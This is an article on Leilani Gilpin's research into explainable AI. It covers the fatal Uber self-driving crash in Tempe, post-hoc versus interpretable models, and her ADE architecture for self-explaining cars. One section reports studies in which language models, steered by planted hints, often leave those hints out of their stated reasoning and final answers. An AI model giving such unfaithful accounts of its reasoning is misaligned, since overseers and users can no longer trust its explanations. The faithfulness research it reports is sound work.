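# Leilani Gilpin on explanation, accountability and trust in safety-critical AI

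## Gilpin's three claims and the crash behind them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to get AI systems to give reasons for their outputs that people can follow. Leilani Gilpin, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, works in this field on what a self-driving car, or any other machine made of many cooperating parts, should be able to report when something goes wrong. She lists the purposes of machines that can make such reports as "diagnosis, accountability, and liability", of which only diagnosis is purely an engineering matter.

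The interest goes back to the Palo Alto Research Center (formerly Xerox PARC), where Gilpin worked from 2013 to 2015 and began work on explanations for medical anomalies. Gilpin then completed a doctorate at MIT in 2020 under Gerald Jay Sussman and Lalana Kagal. The Toyota Research Institute funded the doctoral work, which was part of a project called "The Car Can Explain!". After a year at Sony AI, Gilpin moved to UC Santa Cruz in 2021, to what is now the AI Explainability and Accountability (AIEA) Lab. The lab lists debugging and accountability among the uses of its research, and Gilpin's university page now includes projects on the failures of large language models alongside projects on cars.

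Gilpin's work makes three main claims. The first is that autonomous systems should be able to explain their own failures. In the doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), Gilpin looks forward to machines that are "articulate by design". The second is that such explanations help to establish who is accountable after an accident, meaning who has to answer for the outcome and put it right. Gilpin therefore wants explanations that can be "challenged in an adversarial proceeding". The third is that explaining an opaque model after the fact is not enough. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey by Gilpin, Bau and four colleagues, all then at MIT, comes closest to summing up this claim with the phrase "interpretability alone is insufficient".

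Gilpin argues in the thesis that complex machines must keep internal reports of their own behaviour while they run, so that an investigator can examine a machine's reasons as well as its outputs after an accident. This is consistent with her distrust of after-the-fact explanations, which applies to those that somebody works out later for a component that recorded no reasons.

### Opaque models and explanations of them

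A model is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced an output. Deep neural networks are the usual case. Gilpin and five colleagues use the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. A model can be opaque without being secret. Anyone who has the file can print out every parameter and operation, and Gilpin and her colleagues count such a printout as a perfectly complete explanation, though it would not help a judge.

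A post-hoc explanation works around the problem by using a separate method to explain an output after the network has produced it. One common kind is the saliency map. To make one, a researcher can cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole image. The patches that changed the output most appear brightest on a map laid over the image. If the network's label was "bicycle", the area around the wheels may be bright. A person then knows which pixels mattered, but not how the network got from those pixels to that label.

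Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the explanation, which depends partly on what that person already knows. Completeness, which other researchers often call faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation describes what the model did. They consider an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

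A toy case shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a network takes a number x and computes x². A researcher who cannot see inside it tries inputs close to 3 and fits a straight line to the outputs, which comes out at almost exactly 6x − 9. The line is very accurate near 3. For an input of 3.1, the network gives 9.61 and the line gives 9.6. The line is also very easy to read, since adding one to the input adds six to the output. But the network never multiplies anything by six. For an input of 0, the network gives 0 and the line gives −9. For an input of −3, the network gives 9 and the line gives −27, and a small increase in the input lowers the network's output but raises the line's.

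LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, does the same thing to real networks. It feeds in many slightly altered copies of one input and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model approximates the network around that input, and researchers can measure how closely it matches. The most accurate explanations are hard to read, and the most readable ones often have little predictive power. Gilpin and colleagues would therefore assess a method along the whole range from its simplest account to its most detailed one.

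### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. It was probably the first death involving a self-driving test vehicle. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

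Gilpin discussed the crash 26 days later in a talk, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, at the Software Freedom Law Center's conference *Software Governance and Automobiles* (2018) at Columbia Law School. Gilpin had only a video, the car's speed of about 40 mph and the pedestrian's rough position to go on. The talk named three candidates for blame: the safety driver, whom the video showed looking away; the pedestrian, whose crossing some reports had called reckless; and the vehicle. The vehicle interested Gilpin most, because if it had erred, somebody needed to find out which part had erred and how to fix it.

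Gilpin's provisional view was that the crash "seems unavoidable", though her group had not fully tested this. A rough calculation of stopping distance suggested that the car could not have stopped in time, although with perfect sensor data it might have swerved. In the conference's panel discussion, she complained that Uber had disclosed nothing about what the sensors had picked up, or when. She thought crash data should go at least to the people involved and to explanation researchers, but was less sure that it should be published in full.

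The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released its first findings on 24 May. Fortune reported them under the headline *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) had registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact. The car's logs showed no faults. Eighteen months later, the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), described what the software had done moment by moment.

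| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (from radar) | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
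| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its path |

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its past positions and treated it as new. Without a record of movement, the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary while she walked steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a track to form, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, not across it. The software never labeled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The car slowed slightly at 1.5 seconds for a planned right turn, not in response to Herzberg.

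Emergency braking might still have helped. The Volvo came from the factory with a system that detected pedestrians and braked, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's worked on the same frequencies. Uber's engineers feared false alarms, so they limited hard braking in their own software. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. In Tempe, the one-second wait began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

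Inward-facing video shows the safety driver looking at the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status. But the tablet's log recorded no interaction, and streaming records showed a television programme playing on her phone for the whole trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

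The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included three failures by Uber's self-driving division: poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. In naming a probable cause, the NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability. Its investigators worked from recorded data, without a car that could explain itself, which matters when judging how much such explanations would add.

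These findings overturned the view that the crash was unavoidable. The car was about 350 feet from Herzberg when it first detected her, and it needed roughly 70 feet to stop at full braking on that road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. Volvo simulated the crash with its factory braking switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at a crash dummy on a closed course, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Gilpin's rough calculation was wrong because nobody outside the investigation knew how early the sensors had detected Herzberg,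 which was the information Gilpin had complained of lacking.

The findings also suggest that the list of three candidates is incomplete. All three were at the scene, but the board also attributed part of the cause to Uber's managers and Arizona's regulators, who were not. The vehicle had no broken part of the kind Gilpin had hoped to pinpoint. The sensors worked, and the software discarded its tracking history and delayed its braking because Uber had built it to do so. An engineer looking for a faulty component would have traced the failure to design decisions and the people who made them.

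Gilpin's later account of the crash only partly matches the record. In the thesis, finished about nine months after the final report, Gilpin attributes Herzberg's death to an unresolved disagreement among the car's parts: the vision system kept changing its label, lidar detected a moving object, and the mechanism that combined them ignored it. In the NTSB's timeline, the unstable labels come from lidar, and the conflict is mainly between successive labels. The difference matters because the thesis uses the crash as a test case for ADE, Gilpin's architecture for settling disagreements between a machine's parts. Both accounts include the unstable label, though, and Gilpin's design treats a label that keeps changing as suspicious in itself.

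## Why explaining an opaque model afterwards is not enough

The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash lists the labels that Uber's software assigned to Herzberg, but not what in the lidar data made the software switch from "vehicle" to "other" and back. A post-hoc method could have tried to explain those switches. Gilpin's third claim is that the explanation would still have been inadequate, because such methods mostly address developers' questions and because people often cannot tell whether the explanations are true.

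### What each kind of method can answer

The 2018 survey by Gilpin and colleagues sorts explanation methods by what they explain. Some explain a network's processing, or how a particular input led to a particular output. LIME and saliency maps do this, as do methods that approximate a network with a decision tree or a set of if-then rules. Other methods explain representation, or the information a network holds in its layers and neurons. A researcher might find, for example, that one neuron in an image classifier responds mainly to wheels. The survey also covers explanation-producing systems, which designers build or train to explain their own behavior, sometimes in a sentence beginning with "because".

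These last systems sound like the self-explaining car that Gilpin wants, but the survey points out a weakness in some of them. They learn from explanations that people wrote and produce their own only after the decision, so an explanation can be reasonable even when the grounds for the decision were not.

Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, listed the questions that each kind of method can and cannot answer:

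| Kind of method | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Why did these inputs matter most? What would change the output? |
| Explains representation | What information does the network contain? | Why does that information matter for the output? How did the network learn it? |
| Explanation-producing | How does the network account for its output? | What information contributed to the output? What would lead to a different one? |

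They call the explanations that current methods offer "inside" explanations, because these suit people in the field who want to debug a model. "Outside" explanations are for everyone else, and would answer two questions: why did this happen, and how could it have been different? Someone refused a loan wants to know which attribute counted against them and what would have got them the loan. Perhaps an extra $1,000 a month would have been enough, or the deciding factor was something they could not control, such as their gender, their ethnicity or the time they applied. A saliency map of the application form might show that income mattered, but not how much more the applicant needed.

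The second question is easier to answer than the list suggests. Counterfactual methods look for a change to the input that would reverse the decision, and anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the model on the changed input. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a bank telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan. They also show how a bank could mislead an applicant by choosing which true explanation to give. It could tell a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, and not mention that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

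Inside explanations can still expose a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues mention a classifier that predicted breast cancer very accurately from the resolution of the scanner. Accuracy figures alone would not reveal this fault, but a saliency map might if it highlighted part of the scan unrelated to the patient's body.

### Who the explanation is for

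Gilpin's later work attributes much of the problem to the word "explanation" itself. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers switch between a technical sense of the word and the everyday one, and so can build something that meets a technical definition but helps nobody. Gilpin and her colleagues propose judging each explanation by its role (what someone will use it for), its audience (what that person already knows) and the system's capability (what information it has about its own reasoning).

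Their main example is a self-driving car that drives into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs so they can improve it. The passenger may only need to know that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court needs to know the rules behind the decision to determine who is responsible for the damage. All three explanations could be true, but each would be useless to the other two audiences.

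They therefore propose a "nutrition label" for explanations, with four measures. Two, interpretability and faithfulness, are the scales from the 2018 survey, which called faithfulness "completeness". The two new measures are accuracy (whether the explanation is correct) and elaborateness (how much detail it gives and whether it reaches the root cause).

Accuracy and faithfulness overlap. The paper's example of an accurate explanation is a saliency map that highlights the hospital's name on a cancer scan, which is accurate only in the sense that it is faithful to the model. A label would also report averages, so if a method is 85 per cent faithful (the paper's figure), a person refused a loan cannot tell whether their explanation is among the unfaithful 15 per cent.

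The paper also suggests a level of faithfulness for each audience's explanations: high for developers and regulators, medium for users, and low for people affected by a decision, where the aim is to give them confidence. This is in tension with the 2018 survey, in which Gilpin and colleagues called it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. The label might reconcile the two positions by disclosing the low score, but only if people who know little about machine learning understand the score.

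Trust is the paper's other main concern. A system is trusted if people rely on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Explanations can produce trust without making the system any better, which Gilpin and colleagues call a new "dark pattern", a term for designs that trick users into acting against their own goals. To show how easily this might happen, they cite a famous experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Researchers approached 120 adults at a university copier and asked to go first, sometimes giving a reason and sometimes an empty one: "because I have to make copies". A favour counted as big if the person asking had more pages to copy than the person they approached. Silicon Canals, a news site, gives the share who agreed:

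| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| In a rush | 94% | 42% |

Gilpin and colleagues take the experiment to show that people are satisfied with anything that has the form of an explanation, but the empty reason made a difference only when the request was small. People who have lost a loan or a relative have a great deal at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would respond. There is also some doubt about the finding itself. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the study has more than 1,500 citations and asks how well it has replicated.

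### When language models explain themselves

Language models will explain almost any answer on request, and the explanations usually read well. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), which Gilpin co-wrote, tested whether ChatGPT's explanations were faithful. The researchers asked ChatGPT to judge whether each of 100 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative, and to score the importance of every word from −1 to 1. ChatGPT scored the words before judging the sentence in one version of the test, and afterwards in the other. The researchers compared its scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records how the model's stated confidence changes.

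They used five measures of faithfulness, all based on the idea that removing an important word should affect the prediction. No method was best overall. One measure was the drop in confidence after deleting highly ranked words. On this measure, when ChatGPT explained before judging, its own explanations scored 0.19, against 0.17 for LIME and 0.15 for occlusion. When it judged first, ChatGPT and LIME tied at 0.27 and occlusion scored 0.20. Self-explanations were also much faster to produce, since LIME took about 20 minutes per sentence. But the methods disagreed a great deal about which words mattered, and explaining made ChatGPT less accurate. Its accuracy was 92 per cent without explanations, 88 per cent when it judged first and 85 per cent when it explained first.

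The tie may reflect the test more than the explanations. In the explain-first version, deleting a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words, so there was little variation to measure. ChatGPT also favoured round numbers, and in that version an average sentence had 18 words but fewer than three distinct scores. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was imitating how people explain things, when an explanation should reflect the model's own reasoning.

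Since the 2023 version of ChatGPT, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. To test whether the chain is faithful, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

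Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. Over 41,832 runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model. How developers had trained a model mattered more than its size. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in the models' thinking about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. In Gilpin's terms, the outside explanation often left out what the inside one contained, so a user who read only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had played a part.

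These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that stated reasoning may help people spot dangerous behaviour even when it isn't fully faithful. That is a good reason to keep reading it, but a court would need more than a warning sign.

Some self-explanations are easier to check than others. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) tests three small models that picked out the words behind their own decisions. Their choices matched human judgement well but did not always describe what the model had done. The researchers also asked instead for counterfactuals, which are changed versions of a text that would get a different answer. They could test these by feeding the changed text back to the model. Many of the counterfactuals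 passed, but each one had to be checked separately.

### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. People can follow these models directly, as they can a short list of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations are wrong for one person in ten, and people cannot tell which ones are wrong, they cannot trust any of them.

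An explanation can predict a model's outputs well but be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. Gilpin's 2018 survey cites the ProPublica analysis as a reason why people need explanations, while Rudin considers it an example of an explanation misleading people.

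Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes matched COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance far more by reading the models' results and correcting the data.

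In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Gilpin and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable, all else being equal, but say that replacing an opaque model is not feasible in a system like a self-driving car. They say the model may be opaque because it is proprietary or because the car needs to respond in real time. Neither reason is convincing. Secrecy is a business decision, and a company can keep an interpretable model secret while its own engineers read it. A short list of rules runs faster than a deep network, and explaining the network afterwards is often the slow part, as the 20-minute LIME runs show.

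A better reason is that nobody knows how to build an interpretable model for some of a car's tasks, such as recognising a cyclist from millions of pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can make such networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) concede more in *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that many modern models have no known interpretable version and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. So Gilpin's conclusion probably holds for a car's perception, though not for the reasons in the footnote. It is less clear that it holds for the software that decides where to drive.

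The Tempe crash is a difficult case for both sides. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's past positions whenever it reclassified her, and waited a second before braking hard. Both were design choices that an engineer could state in a sentence. A more readable model would have helped only if someone had read those rules together and asked what would happen to a person whose classification kept changing.

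### The case for post-hoc methods

Gilpin still works on post-hoc methods, so she is claiming only that they are not enough on their own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes individual neurons with logical formulas such as "(cat or car) and white". A formula's score is the number of pixels that both it and the neuron pick out, divided by the number that at least one of them picks out, so a perfect match scores 1.

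There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so earlier researchers used beam search, which builds a formula one concept at a time and keeps only the best few candidates at each step. This can miss a better formula. For example, suppose a neuron fires on pixels 1, 2 and 3 of a six-pixel image. Concept A covers pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6, concept B covers 1, 2 and 4, and concept C covers 1, 3, 5 and 6. B is the best single concept, with a score of 2/4. A search that keeps only B will next find "B and A", which scores 2/3, and adding C does not improve it. But "(C and not A) or B" scores 3/4. The search never finds this formula because it dropped C at the start.

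La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula, within the usual limits on length and form, in a time comparable to beam search. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the earlier explanations were not the best available. The algorithm removes this source of error, but even the best formula describes only where a neuron fires, not what the network does with the result. Gilpin's 2019 table lists this limit for methods that explain representation.

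Practitioners do find post-hoc methods useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 44 per cent said the methods had helped significantly, while 32 per cent said they had helped moderately. But nearly a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or assumed that they were, so some of them may have been satisfied with explanations that were wrong.

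*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence, from a real car. The researchers modified a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, from the self-driving company Motional. The planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers replaced the final scoring layer with CW-Net, which converts the planner's internal state into probabilities for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and then scores the paths from those probabilities alone. In simulation, the modified planner's driving results were within 1 per cent of the original's.

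They then tested the car on closed courses with an experienced safety driver, who could see the concept probabilities on a screen. The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle", and the car set off again once the driver had moved it away from some parked cars. Elsewhere, it stopped beside a traffic cone while the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was ahead. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped there. In an online study, 120 participants watched videos of the incidents and rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first theory on a seven-point scale. Agreement averaged 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who read only that the car had learned from human drivers.

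This is good evidence that explanations can correct a driver's beliefs, but weaker evidence for post-hoc methods in particular. In the main version of CW-Net, the car's choice of path depends on the concepts, which partly follows Rudin's recommendation. CW-Net was purely post-hoc only in the parked-car incident, where the concept display ran alongside the unmodified planner. The concepts were also unreliable, with an average accuracy of 54 per cent and an average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 0.31 out of 1.

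The researchers also left a fourth incident out of their results. The screen had again pointed to a stopped vehicle, but later analysis traced the braking to a fault in the component that generates the paths. The explanation had shifted participants' views here too. This incident illustrates Gilpin's worry about misplaced trust better than the copier experiment does, because the explanation was specific and plausible but wrong.

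In the last test, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, yet the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. This was a wise precaution, because the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had been planning paths that would have hit the rider. Separate safety rules had overruled it and stopped the car. CW-Net had correctly shown that the planner was failing to account for the cyclist, but it could not explain why the car stopped, because the safety rules were in a different part of the car.

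## How a machine could explain its own failure

CW-Net explained only one part of a car, but ADE, the architecture in Gilpin's thesis, is meant to explain the whole machine. It puts a checking program, called a reasonableness monitor, around each major part. An explanation synthesizer then resolves conflicts between the parts and gives the reason.

Gilpin modelled ADE on human committees. The members of a good committee watch one another's work and can correct or expel a member who does it badly. If their supervisor is at fault, they can complain to a higher committee. She concedes that this is less efficient than giving each task to one person, but argues that it is more robust. Her simplified self-driving car has three groups of parts: vision, lidar and "tactics" (the brakes, steering and power). The synthesizer supervises them. Nothing in the version she built supervises the synthesizer,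 although an engineer can change its priorities.

### Turning readings into statements

The parts of a car produce very different data. An image classifier produces words such as "pedestrian", a lidar unit produces a cloud of distance readings, and the car's internal network records numbers such as wheel speed and brake pressure. ADE first turns all of these into short statements in one format, such as "object 4 is moving", so that a program can compare them.

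The program finds the edges of objects in the lidar's distance readings and tracks the objects to describe their movement. For the brakes and steering, it identifies the intervals in which something changed and analyzes the changes using models of the car's mechanics and physics. Gilpin and a colleague tried this on a simulated skid. The program reported that the rear wheels had lost traction and inferred that the force pressing them onto the road must have fallen.

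### Checking each part

A monitor tests a part's statements against rules and commonsense knowledge. Gilpin's standard example is a vision system that reports a mailbox crossing the street. The monitor splits the sentence into an actor, an action and an object. It looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and matches it to one of a few basic physical actions that Gilpin took from Roger Schank's theory of language. "Cross" is a kind of MOVE, and the actor in a MOVE must be able to move by itself, as people, animals and vehicles can. A mailbox is an inanimate object, so the monitor rejects the report and gives that reason.

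If the vision system reports a mailbox crossing the street in a hurricane, the monitor accepts the report because the action is now PROPEL, in which an outside force moves something, and a force can propel a mailbox. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand as extreme conditions, so the monitor does not infer what a hurricane can do.

Gilpin had first tried a looser method, which she described in the 2018 talk. It relied on the database without these basic actions, and it rejected "a penguin eats food" because penguins live in Antarctica and food is kept in the refrigerator.

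To test the later version, Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions, half of them reasonable, and the monitor misclassified 18. ConceptNet caused 14 of the mistakes and the sentence parser caused the other four. For example, the monitor classified a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable because "a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own". ConceptNet listed hamburgers as food and food as an animal. Gilpin also tested the monitor on 24 driving plans, covering every combination of four traffic-light states, three movements, and a pedestrian or none. It classified all of them correctly, as Gilpin expected with so few combinations.

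Gilpin then asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing). The average was 3.94, so the explanations read well, but a wrong explanation can also be convincing.

### Settling disagreements

Each monitor sees only its own part, so the synthesizer needs a way to choose between them. Gilpin gave it four ranked priorities: passenger safety, passengers' perceived safety, their comfort, and efficiency. She implemented only passenger safety, using two rules. An object is a threat if and only if it is moving, near the car and large:

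threat ⇔ moving ∧ near ∧ large

A passenger is safe between one moment and the next if the car keeps the same velocity and no object is a threat at either moment. The synthesizer expands this goal into a tree of conditions:

- The car has the same velocity at both moments.
- At the earlier moment, each object is not moving, or not near, or not large.
- At the later moment, each object is not moving, or not near, or not large.

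At each moment, any one of three facts is enough to rule out an object as a threat. A parked lorry is ruled out because it is not moving, and a plastic bag because it is not large. If none of the three facts holds, the synthesizer records the object as a threat and the safety goal fails.

Gilpin calls the result an argument tree. It records the reasons, so an investigator can see what supported a conclusion and what would have changed it. If the investigator withdraws the statement that an object was moving, for example, the object no longer counts as a threat. New evidence can also weaken a reason. A report of fog would weaken one based on lidar data, because lidar works poorly in fog.

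### The Tempe crash in simulation

Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the Uber crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the log afterwards. CARLA could not simulate a person pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data by hand to allow for the bicycle's length. She also supplied the vision system's labels, which switched between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object" to match the NTSB's preliminary report. The monitors reached these verdicts:

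| Part | What the monitor found | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | The three labels share a location but nothing else | Unreasonable | Discount the labels |
| Lidar | A large object is moving | Reasonable | Avoid the object |
| Tactics | The car has been going fast and straight for 10 seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

The lidar and tactics monitors both judged their parts reasonable, but the lidar monitor recommended avoiding the object and the tactics monitor recommended carrying on. The synthesizer therefore tested the passenger-safety goal, which failed because the object was moving, near and large, and so could not be ruled out as a threat. The synthesizer recorded the object as a threat and gave the lidar priority over the vision labels, but kept the vision system's finding that something was there. It advised, "The best option is to veer and slow down." The reasons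 it gave were that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, that the vision system was inconsistent, and that the lidar data strongly supported avoiding the object.

This shows that ADE can produce a sensible warning from these inputs and list the steps that led to it. It is weak evidence that ADE would have saved Herzberg, because Gilpin wrote the rules after the crash, supplied the labels herself, and checked the result against an official account of what had gone wrong.

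The real car would also have given ADE worse information. If ADE had relied on the Uber software's predictions that Herzberg would stay where she was, the threat rule would have judged her no threat because she was stationary. Gilpin's simulation avoided this by calculating movement from the raw lidar data. A real car would need the same independent check, which might have helped more than the synthesizer.

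The advice is doubtful. By the NTSB's figures, the car could have stopped in time until about a second before impact. The claim that it was going too fast may come from the tactics monitor's rule that a fast-moving car should not stop suddenly. Uber's engineers had a similar preference when they limited hard braking. The advice also breaks the safety rule if the rule is read strictly, because a car that veers and slows does not keep the same velocity. But Gilpin describes velocity in rough categories, so a gentle change might not break the rule.

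Timing is another problem. ADE analysed a finished log, and Gilpin says her models of the car's mechanics and physics would need optimising before they could run in a moving vehicle. An investigator can wait for an explanation, but a warning in Tempe would have had to come within a few seconds.

### Errors inserted into real driving data

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a collection of sensor data from cars driven in Boston and Singapore. Its creators had corrected the labels by hand, so she had to add errors. In each frame, she randomly chose half the objects and gave them a wrong label or a slightly wrong size. ADE then had to find the errors among 18,538 labelled objects. The results are averages over 10 runs:

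| How ADE handled disagreements | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer: reported every part's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always preferred one part, chosen arbitrarily | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Used the passenger-safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority cut the total number of mistakes by more than half, so the synthesizer did improve on the monitors alone. Some of the inserted errors were very hard to find because Gilpin kept the changes in size within the normal range of variation. She reports that with much larger changes, both kinds of mistake almost disappeared.

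But half the objects in this test had errors, far more than a working car should produce. Each row adds up to 100 per cent, so the false alarms in the last row amount to nearly 10 per cent of the correct labels. If only 1 label in 100 were wrong, then among 10,000 objects ADE would catch about 97 of the 100 errors but also flag about 950 correct labels, so nine out of ten alarms would be false. Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

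ADE can detect an error and still recommend the wrong response. In one example, Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone". The monitor correctly flagged the object as too tall for a cone, but the output ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", which is where the pedestrian was. Elsewhere in the thesis, Gilpin says that a car should discount an unreasonable label without disregarding the object. ADE's output recommends the same mistake that she blames for the Tempe crash, in which the software ignored what lidar had detected.

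Gilpin also wanted to test ADE on errors that real vision systems had made on nuScenes. She could not, because most of the best systems were not open source and she found no trained model she could use. The published tests therefore do not show how well ADE handles the mistakes a real car makes.

### What the rules leave out

The threat rule requires movement, so it would not flag a fire engine parked across the car's lane. Gilpin is more cautious in the thesis's prose, where she says that a car should stop for any large object it cannot identify. The rule needs to check whether the object is in the car's path, because if "moving" were just deleted, every car parked along a street would count as a threat. Gilpin's monitors for driving plans already have a similar rule for pedestrians, so this gap looks fixable.

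Passengers are the only people included in the four priorities. ADE recommended avoiding Herzberg because large moving objects endanger the people in the car. Whether it would recommend avoiding a small child depends on what the designer counts as large. Gilpin acknowledges that people have to set the priorities by hand, and that deciding which outside factors to include leads to the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whom to save when someone must be harmed. Designers could add pedestrian safety, but would then have to rank it against the other priorities.

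Monitors can also miss plausible mistakes. Gilpin notes that a caption can describe a reasonable scene that isn't the one in the picture. "Vehicle" and "bicycle" are both plausible labels for an object on a road at night. The switching between them was suspicious, but if Uber's software had consistently used "vehicle", a commonsense check of the label would have found nothing wrong. Gilpin suggests replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score, but a plausible wrong label would still score well.

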